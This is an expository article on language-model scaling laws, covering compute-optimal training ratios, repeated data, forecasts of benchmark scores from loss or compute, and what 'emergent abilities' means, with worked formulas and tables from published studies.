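The two papers differ over how much the counting explains. Pearce and Song call it the main cause, but they were explaining the adjusted exponent of 0.73. Explaining the raw 0.88, as Porian and colleagues set out to do, also requires the warmup and the tuning. Both papers trace the error to effects that are large in small models and fade in big ones, which is why a trend that looked nearly perfect in 2020 was a poor guide for GPT-3.

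### Testing the fits

The rule of 20 tokens per parameter has held up well. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, noticed that the parameter counts in the DeepMind paper differed by up to 15.2% from those implied by the model designs it listed. They repeated the fit with three different sets of counts, and the best ratio stayed near 20 each time. When they deliberately multiplied every count by the same factor, the ratio changed but stayed constant as compute grew. When they added a fixed number to every count, which matters most for small models, the ratio drifted with compute and the exponent a ranged from 0.20 to 0.48. Leaving embeddings out of the count is roughly this second kind of error. These tests reuse the original Chinchilla runs, so they show that the analysis is robust but not that new runs would agree.

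New runs have agreed only approximately. The Chinese company DeepSeek found an exponent of 0.578 for model size on a dataset where Porian and colleagues found 0.518. DeepSeek attributed its result to the quality of the text, while Porian and colleagues suspect that DeepSeek's runs repeated some of it. Such small differences matter over long extrapolations. The exponents from the first and third DeepMind methods differ by only 0.04, but for a model with a trillion parameters, one method gives 21 trillion training tokens and the other 94 trillion.

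Lourie and colleagues found that poor tuning can hide the scaling law in small models altogether. Once they had tuned thoroughly, other choices mattered less. Six ways of counting parameters all gave reasonable laws. Learning-rate decay hardly affects the best split of compute between model size and data, but it cut the squared error of the loss forecast for a larger test model by 98%.

Their best-tuned law, fitted to models of 4 to 34 million parameters, held for one of 268 million. Beyond that size, they found a statistical limit that tuning does not remove. They drew several independent samples of 128 runs at each of four sizes and fitted a law to each sample. The curves agreed near the data and then spread apart, because each implied a different irreducible loss. This uncertainty can reverse a choice between designs. Of two transformer designs they compared, one was better at every size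 they trained. The other appeared to overtake it at larger sizes if each design had its own irreducible loss, but not if the two shared one.

*(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) surveyed more than 50 papers on scaling and found that many omit details needed to reproduce the fit, so readers often can't check for such problems. The choice of equation, training set-up and fitting method can each change a study's conclusions, including its estimate of the best ratio of tokens to parameters. Lourie and colleagues cite the survey as evidence that laws based on models of 100 million parameters or fewer are unreliable, and attribute much of that unreliability to poor tuning.

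All these fits assume that the curve keeps one shape. Caballero and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, drop this assumption and join several power laws smoothly together. With a single break, their formula can be written as

y = m + k × x^(−p) × (1 + (x/x₀)^(1/s))^(−qs)

Here x is the quantity that grows, such as compute, and m is the level that the curve approaches. Well below the break at x₀, the bracket is close to 1 and the exponent is p. Well above it, the exponent is p + q, so the curve steepens if q is positive and flattens if q is negative. The value of s determines how gradual the change is.

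Kaplan and colleagues saw one such break, a visible lump in their compute curve where the best network went from one layer to two, and they excluded one-layer networks from the fit. With enough breaks the formula can match any smooth curve, so a close fit to existing data proves little. Caballero and colleagues report that a few breaks are usually enough and that the formula extrapolates accurately. But data from below a break may contain no sign that the break is coming. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) argues that these extrapolations are inherently uncertain, which a single best-fitting curve does not show.

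A fitted law is therefore safest when developers use it to extrapolate a short way from well-tuned models on the same kind of text. Predictions of the loss after several more ten-fold increases in compute depend heavily on the irreducible loss, which is among the hardest values to estimate.

### Small models trained past the optimum

Training on 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a given amount of training compute. This ratio does not account for the compute needed to run the model afterwards, which is about two operations per parameter for every token. A company that expects heavy use may therefore prefer a smaller model trained on far more text.

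The refitted formula predicts that a model with 35 billion parameters, half of Chinchilla's size, would match Chinchilla's loss if it trained on about 3.6 trillion tokens. That is 2.6 times as much text and takes 30% more training compute. The smaller model needs half as much compute to process each token, so after about 2.5 trillion tokens of use it would have used less compute overall, including training. A model a quarter of Chinchilla's size would need about 21 times the text and over five times the training compute. Below about 11 billion parameters, no amount of text would be enough, because the formula's size term alone exceeds Chinchilla's reducible loss.

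Many developers have made this trade. Qwen3-1.7B, the small open model with slightly more training compute than GPT-3, was trained on about 21,000 tokens per parameter, a thousand times the Chinchilla ratio. A small model trained on this many tokens per parameter can use ten times the compute of another model and have nearly the same loss.

### When fresh text runs out

Under the Chinchilla recipe, training text must grow as the square root of compute, so a hundred times the compute requires ten times the text. By DeepMind's first method, a compute-optimal model with ten trillion parameters would need 216 trillion tokens. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) notes that web text grows roughly linearly while training compute grows exponentially, and concludes that data will be the real constraint. High-quality data is especially scarce for code, mathematics, medicine and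 languages other than English.

The simplest response is to train on the same text more than once. Each complete pass is called an epoch. Chinchilla itself went through its Wikipedia articles 3.4 times, but the runs behind its formula used less than one epoch, so the formula does not describe repetition. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, extended it with a large set of controlled experiments. They replaced the number of training tokens, D, with an effective number, D′, that counts repeated text for less:

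D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of repetitions after the first pass, and R* is a constant that sets how quickly repetition loses its value. If R* were 15, four passes would be worth 3.7 times as much as one pass, close to the four times that all-fresh text would give. Sixteen passes would be worth 10.5 times as much as one, and no number of passes could be worth more than 16 times as much.

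This limits how far the loss can fall. If Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens were the only text in existence, unlimited repetition with R* at 15 would lower the data term in the refitted formula only from 0.075 to 0.027. After that, only a larger model could reduce the loss further, by shrinking the size term. Muennighoff and colleagues found that adding computer code to the training text allowed a further two-fold increase in scale.

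The formula may overestimate the value of repeated data, because effective data never falls as the number of passes rises. In practice, a model can start to memorise its training text and become worse on new text. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* therefore treats the point at which further passes make the model worse as something to measure.

How much a model gains from repeated text also depends on how it is trained. Ordinary language models learn to predict each token from the ones before it, so every pass through the text trains them on the same predictions. Diffusion language models learn to fill in hidden tokens anywhere in a passage, and different tokens can be hidden on each pass. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) compared the two using the 2023 framework and found that diffusion models do better when text is scarce and compute is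 plentiful. For a developer with more compute than fresh text, the gain from a ten-fold increase in compute may depend as much on the training method as on the split between model size and data.

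## Whether lower loss means greater capability

Scaling laws predict a language model's loss, which its users never see. The second claim is that as loss falls, models get better at downstream tasks such as answering exam questions or writing code. A small difference in loss can accompany a large difference in ability, as it did for Gopher and Chinchilla. If the relationship were regular, a developer could predict how many points ten times the compute would add to a score. Researchers have tried to predict scores from compute, either directly or by predicting loss first, and they disagree about how often this works.

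### Forecasts that go through the loss

In a two-step forecast, a developer first uses a scaling law to predict a large model's loss and then uses a second curve to convert that loss into a score. The second curve is usually S-shaped, because scores have a floor and a ceiling. On a test with four options per question, for instance, guessing already earns 25%. A common choice is the logistic curve:

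score = floor + (ceiling − floor) / (1 + e^(k(L − L₀)))

Here L is the loss, L₀ is the loss at which the score is halfway between floor and ceiling, and k sets how steep the curve is. Suppose the floor is 25%, the ceiling is 100%, L₀ is 2.0 and k is 20. As the loss falls from 2.2 to 1.8 in steps of 0.1, the score rises from 26% to 34%, 62.5%, 91% and 99%. Each 0.1 drop in loss raises the score by about 8 points at either end of this range and about 29 points in the middle.

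In the steep middle of the curve, a small error in the forecast loss also produces a large error in the predicted score. If the true loss is 2.0 and the forecast is 1.98, an error of 1%, the predicted score is about 7 points too high.

Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024) tested the method on 104 models with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*. They trained the models on three public text collections, many of them with far more text per parameter than the Chinchilla ratio. This extra training shifted the loss curve but barely changed its slope, so they could still extrapolate it. Using runs with less than a three-hundredth of the compute, they predicted the loss of a model with 1.4 billion parameters and 900 billion training tokens to within 0.7%.

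For the second step they used a simpler curve than the logistic one:

error rate = ε − k × e^(−γL)

The constant ε is roughly the error rate of a model that guesses, and k and γ determine how quickly the error rate drops below that level as the loss falls. They then forecast the results of a 6.9-billion-parameter model from runs with a twentieth of its compute. The table gives the gap between the predicted and measured error rates, as a percentage of the measured one:

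| Training text | ARC-Easy | LAMBADA | OpenBookQA | HellaSwag | Average of 17 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 29% | 15% | 17% | 80% | 0.14% |
| RedPajama | 5% | 14% | 8% | 26% | 0.05% |
| RefinedWeb | 26% | 17% | 2% | 82% | 2.9% |

The forecasts of the average score were excellent, but those for single tasks were often poor. Averaging helps because the quirks of different tasks partly cancel out. The 0.05% error was probably also partly luck. The same method missed by 3.6% for the 1.4-billion-parameter model, and when Gadre and colleagues left one model out of the second fit, the 0.05% error grew to 10.6%. They needed about eleven times as much compute to fit the curve for scores as to fit the one for loss. They also kept only the 17 of 46 tasks on which a 154-million-parameter model already beat guessing by 10 points.

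### Forecasts straight from compute

Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) at Apple, in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, leave out the loss altogether. They fit one power law to the logarithm of accuracy:

−ln Q = A / C^α

C is training compute, and A and α are constants for each benchmark. Q is accuracy, rescaled for multiple-choice tests so that guessing counts as 0 and a perfect score as 1. This law produces an S-shaped curve without a second step. For example, if each ten-fold increase in compute multiplies −ln Q by 0.6, a model that starts at 4% rises to 14%, 31%, 50%, 66% and 78%, with gains that grow at first and then shrink.

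The Apple team trained 130 models, the largest with 17 billion parameters and 350 billion training tokens, and tested them on 12 benchmarks. They fitted the law to runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP and used it to predict runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The predictions were off by 2.0 percentage points on average, from 0.5 on SciQ (science questions) to 5.6 on GSM8K (school mathematics problems). A broken power law with one break was off by 2.5 points on average, although it did better on six benchmarks. In a separate comparison, the direct law was off by 1.5 points and two versions of the two-step method by 4.4 and 4.7. Krajewski and colleagues attribute the difference to errors in the first step that the second step amplifies.

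This is good evidence for the direct method, but the test covers less than a ten-fold increase in compute, whereas Gadre and colleagues extrapolated twenty-fold. The law also assumes a fixed ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, although a longer formula covers other ratios, and the team fitted it only to runs that beat guessing by at least 5 points.

The training text also has to suit the task. The main experiments used 75% web text, 15% computer code and 10% mathematics. When models were trained instead on C4, a collection of ordinary web text, accuracy still rose predictably on eight benchmarks, but at the scales tested, more compute did not raise their coding and mathematics results above chance.

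OpenAI used a similar law in 2023 to forecast GPT-4's results on HumanEval, a benchmark in which models write short Python functions. A model's pass rate on a problem is the share of its attempts that work. OpenAI found that the average of −ln(pass rate) over a set of problems fell approximately as a power law in training compute. It fitted this law to models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute and recorded its predictions before GPT-4's training finished.

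The logarithm makes hard problems count for more. A pass rate of 50% contributes 0.7 to the average, and a pass rate of 1% contributes 4.6. A pass rate of zero would make the average infinite, so the method works only for problems that even the small models sometimes solve. OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. It reports very accurate predictions for the third-easiest group and nearly as accurate ones for most of the others, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group. As with the loss forecast, OpenAI doesn't say how large the errors were.

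This forecast spanned three ten-fold increases in compute, far more than either academic study. But it covered one kind of task, and it excluded the problems for which a forecast would have been most informative. Krajewski and colleagues later found that pass rates on coding problems also follow a power law in the number of attempts a model is allowed, and that extra attempts help more when the model was trained with more compute.

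### Why averages are easier to predict than single tasks

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, went back to the 46 tasks in Gadre's study and looked at each one separately. They called a task predictable if its score lay close to a straight line once they had transformed the loss, for instance by turning it into perplexity. Only 18 tasks, or 39%, met this standard. They sorted the other 28 into five groups:

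- tasks on which larger models did worse
- tasks on which the trend changed direction
- tasks with an upward trend but a great deal of noise
- tasks with no clear trend
- "breakthrough" tasks, whose scores followed an S-shaped curve

The 39% counts only the tasks on which scores improved predictably; larger models also scored higher on the noisy and breakthrough tasks. Lourie, Hu and Cho count an S-shaped curve as unpredictable because its early, flat part gives little sign of the later rise. They set no numerical cut-off for a close fit, so another reader of the same charts might get a somewhat different figure.

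Both studies can be right, because they answer different questions about the same data. Gadre and colleagues forecast an average over tasks they had selected for a clear signal, and had warned that predictions for individual tasks were much noisier. Lourie, Hu and Cho judged every task individually, including many that were too hard for models of this size. The Apple results are for individual benchmarks, but they come from larger models, well-established tests and a single training method. The claim that scores improve predictably with compute is therefore well supported for broad averages, and for some individual tests once models are clearly above chance, but it is not safe to assume it holds for a task that nobody has checked.

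The result for a single task can also depend on how researchers measure it, so some irregular scaling is probably a fault of the test or the experiment. Lourie, Hu and Cho compared ten tasks that appeared both in Gadre's study and in another large collection of models, and three scaled differently in the two studies. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, scores rose smoothly in one study and changed direction in the other, which used fewer answer choices. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in one study because that study's models covered too narrow a range of losses. The researchers dropped another task, SIQA, from their analysis because a version of the testing software contained wrong answers.

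Poor tuning may be another cause. Lourie and colleagues argue in their 2026 work on small models that forecasts of task scores have the same tuning problems as forecasts of loss, and more, because each score depends on further choices about training and testing.

### How wrong answers weaken the link

Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, trace part of the difficulty to the way testers score multiple-choice questions. The usual calculation has four steps:

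1. Find the log-likelihood of the correct option, which is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives it as a continuation of the question.
2. Convert this into an ordinary probability.
3. Divide by the total probability of all the listed options, which gives the correct option's share.
4. Mark the answer as right if the correct option has the largest share, and as wrong otherwise.

The first two steps depend only on the correct option, but the last two also depend on the wrong ones. Suppose three models of increasing size answer a question whose correct option is A. Most of the probability goes to text that isn't among the options at all:

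| | Small model | Medium model | Large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of A (correct) | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| Probability of B | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Probability of C | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Probability of D | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Loss on A | 3.9 | 2.8 | 1.6 |
| Share of A among the options | 40% | 33% | 61% |
| Mark | right | wrong | right |

The loss on the correct answer, A, falls steadily, as a scaling law would predict. The medium model still gets the question wrong because the probability it gives to B has risen faster than the probability it gives to A. To predict whether a model will answer correctly, a forecaster would need to know how both probabilities change.

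To measure this effect, Schaeffer and colleagues tested five families of models on many multiple-choice benchmarks. For each question, they calculated the correlation between score and training compute across the models in a family. On ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions, about 90% of the questions had a correlation above 0.75 when the score was the log-likelihood of the correct option. That fell to about 40% when the score was the correct option's share of the probability assigned to all the answer options. Scoring answers simply as right or wrong weakened the correlations further. The other benchmarks showed a similar pattern.

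Replacing the right-or-wrong mark with the Brier score, a continuous metric, did not restore the link. Schaeffer had proposed continuous metrics in 2023 as a remedy for apparently sudden jumps in ability, but the Brier score also depends on the probabilities a model assigns to the wrong options.

An earlier paper, *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (Xia, Artetxe and colleagues, 2022), found that both right and wrong answers became more probable as models grew, across 74 multiple-choice tasks from BIG-bench. The researchers had expected larger models to find the wrong answers less likely. Larger models are better at predicting what an answer to the question would look like, which also raises the probability of plausible wrong answers. Scores improved because the gap between the probabilities of the right and wrong answers gradually widened.

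This explains why results on individual questions are erratic, but it does not rule out forecasts for a whole benchmark. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that the effect doesn't average out, because a shift in probability between two wrong options may or may not change the mark, depending on how close the leading options were in probability. But the Apple team found smooth curves for multiple-choice benchmarks, so much of the variation between questions must cancel out. The remaining uncertainty matters most when the leading options are close on many questions.

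### When equal loss means equal ability

If loss determines ability, two models with the same loss should be equally capable whatever their size. Xia and colleagues tested this with OPT, Meta's family of open models with 125 million to 175 billion parameters. They used checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at intervals during training, to compare large models early in training with small ones near the end. At the same perplexity, models of different sizes did about equally well on the BIG-bench tasks and made similar predictions for individual tokens. Perplexity predicted a model's behaviour better than its size or training compute did.

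All the OPT models had learned from the same text, and this turns out to be essential. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, used more than 6,000 checkpoints to find out which choices change the relationship between a model's loss on general text and its loss on the correct answers to test questions. The two losses followed a simple formula:

L_test − E_test = K × (L_text − E_text)^κ

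Each E is the lowest loss that the model could reach on that kind of material, and K and κ are constants. Changing the model's size, the length of text it could read at once or the settings of the training procedure had almost no effect on the curve. Changing the tokenizer had a small effect. So did replacing the transformer with Mamba, a network design that works quite differently. Changing the training text moved the whole curve. Three of their models illustrate this, each after about 8 billion tokens of training:

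| Design | Training text | Loss on general text | Loss on test answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama (transformer), 417 million parameters | C4 | 3.58 | 4.78 |
| Mamba, 421 million parameters | C4 | 3.61 | 4.75 |
| Llama (transformer), 417 million parameters | FineWeb-Edu | 3.58 | 4.04 |

The two Llama models have the same average loss on general text, but the one trained on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of web pages selected for their educational value, predicts test answers much better. The two C4 models are almost equal on both measures despite their different designs. Improving the training data can therefore make a model more capable without lowering its general loss.

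The text used to measure loss matters for the same reason. Lourie, Hu and Cho compared models trained on C4 with models trained on RedPajama, using their scores at equal loss on CoQA, a test of conversational question answering. RedPajama seemed the better training text when they measured loss on C4, but C4 seemed better when they measured it on computer code.

Lourie and colleagues (2026) draw conclusions from small models by relying on the rule that equal perplexity means equal capability, which they call the "perplexity-capability correspondence." That rule goes further than the evidence in *LLMs on the Line*, which measures loss on the correct answers, not accuracy. On ARC-Challenge, a Mamba model in that study never did better than guessing, even though its loss on the correct answers fell along the predicted curve throughout.

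The rule may have other exceptions. Mayilvahanan and colleagues mention research in which adding layers gradually during training changed how perplexity translated into accuracy. They suspect that a common way of sharing parameters between a model's first and last layers may also shift the curve. The rule covers only base models. It is best supported for those trained on the same text by ordinary methods, and it is a poor way to compare different companies' products.

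### Tasks that get worse with scale, and later reversals

On some tasks, models with lower loss have done worse. Training rewards a model for predicting what people write, and the most likely continuation is not always the right answer. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie et al., 2023) describes a public contest that offered cash prizes for finding tasks on which larger models do worse. It presents 11 datasets collected through the contest and proposes four causes. Larger models may repeat a memorised passage when the instructions ask for something else, imitate undesirable patterns in their training text, solve an easier task that resembles the real one, or draw the wrong lesson from worked examples that are correct but misleading.

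The last cause affects Hindsight Neglect, a task that *Agentic Large Language Models* describes in detail. The model has to judge whether a bet was worth taking, given the odds. In the worked examples, every good bet happens to win and every bad bet happens to lose. The test question breaks this pattern. For example, someone might accept a 90% chance of losing $50 for a 10% chance of winning $5, and win. The bet was bad, but a model that has learned the simpler rule that winning bets are good will answer wrongly. A model too weak to notice any pattern in the examples could do better by guessing.

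Many of these trends reversed in still larger models. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) found that scores on six of the eleven tasks fell with scale at first and then rose. With one worked example in the prompt, all the tasks became either U-shaped or flat. When the models also wrote out their reasoning, scores on many of the U-shaped tasks rose with scale across all model sizes. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 reversed the downward trend on Hindsight Neglect. A likely explanation is that medium-sized models are capable enough to be misled by the distraction, but only larger ones can ignore it and do the real task.

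The reversals support the claim that scale helps, but they also make forecasting harder. Extending the downward trend would have given the wrong prediction for GPT-4. McKenzie and colleagues note that scores can also rise at first and then fall, so improvement among small models does not guarantee that larger ones will do better.

Among newer models, larger ones still do worse than smaller ones on some questions. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) found such questions in standard benchmarks for four families of open models. Their share of a benchmark ranged from 3.9% (the science and mathematics part of MMLU) to 11.3% (BoolQ). On these questions, Llama models with 2 billion to 13 billion parameters scored 48–68%, and those with 70 billion to 405 billion scored 41–54%. The size of the gap is not surprising, since these are by definition the questions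 on which the larger models did badly, and chance could account for some of it. There are also few enough of these questions that overall scores can still rise with scale.

### Learned forecasts and attainable scores

In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) train a small neural network to forecast a model's task scores, instead of using a formula. The network learned from 144 public training runs of models with 90 million to 1 billion parameters, each tested on 66 tasks. To forecast a new run, it receives the model's scores so far and the probabilities the model gives to 256,000 individual tokens. These probabilities show detail that average loss hides, because two models can have the same average loss while doing well on different tokens.

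Given the first fifth of a training run, the network predicted later scores with an average error of 1.99 percentage points. Logistic curves had an average error of 3.56 points, even though the researchers gave them the true future loss. The network correctly predicted which of two models would eventually score higher 76.6% of the time, compared with about 64% for the logistic curves. Its advantage was greatest on model families unlike those it was trained on.

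A version of the network that used only past scores, not loss, beat the logistic curves on nine of the ten main benchmarks. A model's past scores on a task may therefore be more useful than its average loss for predicting how it will do on that task. But Hu and colleagues were forecasting the rest of a training run that had already begun, and a developer deciding whether to pay for a model with ten times the compute has no early scores from that model.

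Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, ask instead how good a model with a given amount of pretraining compute can become after further training. They collected results for about 7,000 open models and fitted an S-shaped curve to the 98th percentile of scores at each level of compute. In other words, only the top 2% of models should score above the curve. The 98th percentile is less sensitive than the single best score to a faulty measurement or a freak result. At 10²⁴ FLOP, the curves give these attainable scores:

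| Benchmark | What it tests | Attainable score |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | following precise instructions | 83% |
| BBH | a selection of hard BIG-bench tasks | 70% |
| MMLU-Pro | a harder version of MMLU | 56% |
| MATH Level 5 | difficult competition mathematics | 54% |
| MUSR | reasoning about long stories | 54% |
| GPQA | graduate-level science | 42% |

These attainable scores rose with compute much more consistently than the scores of base models, which sometimes fell as model size increased. Base models were already close to the curve on knowledge tests such as MMLU-Pro. They were far below it on mathematics and instruction-following, where the developer's further training accounted for most of the difference.

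Zhang and colleagues tested whether the curves would last by fitting them to models from one period and checking them against models from the next. On BBH, GPQA, MMLU-Pro and MUSR, the share of newer models below the curve stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98%. In mathematics, more than the intended 2% of newer models scored above the curve, because developers kept finding ways to get better results from the same pretraining compute. The curves describe what the most successful developers have achieved, so a typical developer with the same budget should expect a lower score.

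## What "emergent ability" means

The third claim is that some abilities appear suddenly at certain scales. Its usual form comes from *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, by Wei and colleagues, which defines an emergent ability as one that larger models have and smaller models lack. Researchers use this definition more than any other, according to *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a 2025 survey by Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci. Wei and colleagues trace the idea to the physicist Philip Anderson's 1972 essay *More Is Different*, on how a change in quantity can produce a change in kind.

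Researchers usually identify emergent abilities by two features, sharpness and unpredictability. An ability is sharp if scores stay near the level of random guessing up to some amount of compute and then climb well above that level. It is unpredictable if smaller models' scores show no sign of the rise. The definition doesn't strictly require either feature, because an ability could be absent from small models and then grow slowly, or it could appear at a scale that someone had forecast.

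### Cases from the 2022 survey

Wei and colleagues collected examples from several families of models, including LaMDA and PaLM, both developed by Google. Some are tasks, and others are techniques that help only large models:

| Ability | Models | Measure | Approximate threshold (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers | GPT-3 | Share of answers exactly right | 2 × 10²² |
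| MMLU exam questions | GPT-3, Gopher, Chinchilla | Accuracy, where guessing earns 25% | 3–5 × 10²³ |
| Word in Context (does a word have the same meaning in two sentences?) | PaLM | Accuracy, where guessing earns 50% | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |
| Chain-of-thought prompting on mathematical word problems | LaMDA | Gain in accuracy over ordinary prompting | 1 × 10²³ |

Chain-of-thought prompting uses worked examples in the prompt to lead the model to write out intermediate steps before its answer. Below the threshold, it did no better than asking for the answer directly. A related technique, which trains a model to write intermediate results when adding eight-digit numbers, began to help at only 9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. The thresholds in the survey differ by a factor of about 28,000, so there is no single scale at which models become capable.

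A model's failure at a task can be misleading, as results on the Word in Context benchmark show. GPT-3 did no better than guessing when given one worked example, and its developers suggested that its design or training objective might be the cause. Chinchilla also failed, but the largest version of PaLM then succeeded with the same general design as GPT-3, using roughly nine times the compute of the second-largest PaLM.

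Exactly where a threshold falls depends on what counts as having the ability. In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) report GPT-3's accuracy on three-digit addition as under 1% for models with fewer than 6 billion parameters, 8% at 13 billion and 80% at 175 billion. Wei and colleagues put the threshold at the 13-billion-parameter model, which still gets most sums wrong. Someone who needed usually correct answers would put it at the largest model, which took 14 times as much compute to train.

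Few models lie near the thresholds, either. The two largest Gopher models in the survey have 7.1 billion and 280 billion parameters, and the larger used 43 times as much compute. Gopher's MMLU score rose from near guessing to 60% between those sizes, but we can't tell from the data whether it jumped or climbed steadily. Rogers and Luccioni (2023) make this objection more generally in *Key Claims in LLM Research Have a Long Tail of Footnotes*, and expect that models of intermediate size would reveal smooth transitions.

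In a 2023 reply, Wei accepted the point about missing sizes but argued that tasks still differ greatly in how predictable they are. OpenAI forecast GPT-4's coding results from models with a thousandth of its compute, while some other results cannot be extrapolated even from models half the size. Rogers and Luccioni answer that this comparison is unfair because OpenAI chose its test in advance and designed its training to be predictable, which nobody had done for the tasks in the survey.

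### How BIG-bench scored sudden improvement

BIG-bench, the collection of more than 200 tests that supplied many of these cases, came with a way to measure suddenness. Its developers, Srivastava and colleagues (2022), arranged each task's scores by model size and calculated two numbers:

linearity = I / √(mean of the squared steps)

breakthroughness = I / √(median of the squared steps)

Here I is the difference between the highest and lowest scores, and it is negative if the larger of those two models has the lower score. A step is the change in score from one model to the next. A single large jump raises the mean of the squared steps but hardly affects their median, so it lowers linearity and raises breakthroughness.

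Berti and colleagues give an example with four models that score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%. The table compares it with an even rise, and with the same jump after two models of intermediate size have been added:

| Scores in order of model size | Linearity | Breakthroughness |
|---|---|---|
| 5, 33, 62, 90 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 5, 10, 20, 90 | 2.1 | 8.5 |
| 5, 10, 20, 43, 67, 90 | 4.5 | 3.7 |

The last two rows could come from the same underlying curve, with breakthroughness falling by more than half only because someone trained two more models. The measure can also become very large when most models score near zero, because the median step is then tiny.

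Srivastava and colleagues found that the tasks on which models improved gradually often depended on knowledge or memorisation. Sudden improvement was more common on tasks that involved several steps or components, or that used a brittle scoring rule. Examples include identifying chemical elements and doing arithmetic with altered rules. Many of the jumps disappeared when the scoring gave partial credit. This observation later developed into the argument that emergence is an artefact of measurement.

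Wei and colleagues sorted 210 BIG-bench tasks by hand, labelling a task emergent only if two of them agreed. They set no numerical cut-off for "near-random" performance. They found no clear pattern in which kinds of task were emergent. Analogies, truthfulness and social reasoning had some of the highest shares of emergent tasks, while arithmetic and mathematics had fairly low ones. The need for several steps is therefore at best a partial explanation of emergence.

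Chance in training can also determine whether an ability seems to appear suddenly as models grow. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small transformers to count and to add, then tested them on sequences longer than any in training. They repeated the training at least 200 times at each model size, varying only the random seed, which determines a model's starting parameters and the order of its training examples. With one seed, the counting score jumped as models grew, while with another it rose almost in a straight line.

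At many sizes, addition models of the same size fell into two groups, those that had learned to handle longer sums and those that had not. The share that succeeded grew gradually with size over most of the range. A developer who trains one model per size sees a jump when a success follows a failure, even though the chance of success may have risen only slightly. These models were tiny, and repeating the experiment at the scale of GPT-3 would be far too expensive. But nearly all published cases of emergence come from one training run per size.

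### Predictable loss and surprising abilities

Smooth scaling laws do not rule out jumps on particular tasks, because any one task accounts for only a tiny part of the text that the average loss covers. Ganguli and colleagues compare this to weather, where seasonal averages are easier to predict than the temperature on a given day.

A model could suddenly learn arithmetic without visibly changing its loss curve. Suppose that one token in a million in the test text is the answer to a sum. If the model's loss on these tokens fell from 3 to 0, its overall loss would fall by 0.000003. Ten times the compute at Chinchilla's scale lowers the overall loss by about 0.05, more than ten thousand times as much.

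This shows that the two patterns are compatible, but it does not explain why a particular ability would appear abruptly. Ganguli and colleagues wrote that it was unclear when or why this happens. One of their examples is fairly modest. When a Google model doubled in size, the share of generated programs that solved a given problem rose from 6% to 13%, after very small gains over the previous hundred-fold increase.

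Ganguli and colleagues describe another source of surprise, which doesn't require a sudden jump in ability. People can ask a language model about anything, so an ability may go unnoticed until somebody tries it. In one experiment, they used language models to recommend items to users, a job for which developers normally build specialised systems. Larger models did this better. The models' developers had not set out to build a recommendation system, and might not have known they had a simple one without this test.

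### Four meanings and three hard cases

Writers on emergence use the word in at least four senses:

- **New in larger models:** smaller models lack the ability and larger ones have it.
- **Sudden:** the score rises steeply over a short range of scale.
- **Unpredicted:** nobody forecast the ability from smaller models.
- **Reorganised:** the inside of the model changes in a way that supports the new ability, as the arrangement of molecules changes when water freezes.

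Rogers and Luccioni also found "emergent" used for abilities that developers did not explicitly train for, and even for anything a model learns in pretraining. They think "learned" would be an adequate word for the latter. An ability with no basis in the training text would be more remarkable, but they know of no evidence for one, and nobody outside the company could check for one in a model whose training data is undisclosed.

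The four senses often coincide, which makes them easy to confuse. Three cases separate them:

| Case | New in larger models | Sudden | Unpredicted | Reorganised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 answers trivia questions after a few examples | No clear threshold | No | Yes, before anyone tested it | Unknown |
| Models learn to use earlier text during training | Missing only from one-layer models | Yes | No, once researchers had seen the pattern | Yes |
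| PaLM beats guessing on 14 tasks where larger models fail | No | Unclear | Yes | Unknown |

Given a few examples, GPT-3 beat the best specialised systems on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge. Some researchers called its performance from a few examples emergent because nobody had anticipated it. Yet Wei and colleagues point out that GPT-3's trivia score rose smoothly with scale, so this need not be an emergent ability in their sense. The result was surprising because of a lack of measurements; a forecaster who had tested the smaller models could have predicted it by extending the curve.

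Olsson and colleagues (2022) studied 34 transformers during training. According to Kendiukhov's *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025), every model with more than one layer changed abruptly after about 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. Before the change, a model's loss late in a passage was less than 0.15 lower than its loss near the start. Afterwards, the difference was about 0.4, so the model was making much better use of the earlier text.

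At the same moment, the models formed induction heads, which are pairs of components that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict that the same token will follow it again. This change is sudden and is a reorganisation in a fairly literal sense. But suddenness alone does not make an ability unpredictable, since anyone who had seen these results could have forecast roughly when the next similar model would change. The jump also occurs while a single model trains, not between finished models of different sizes, although training a model for longer also uses more compute.

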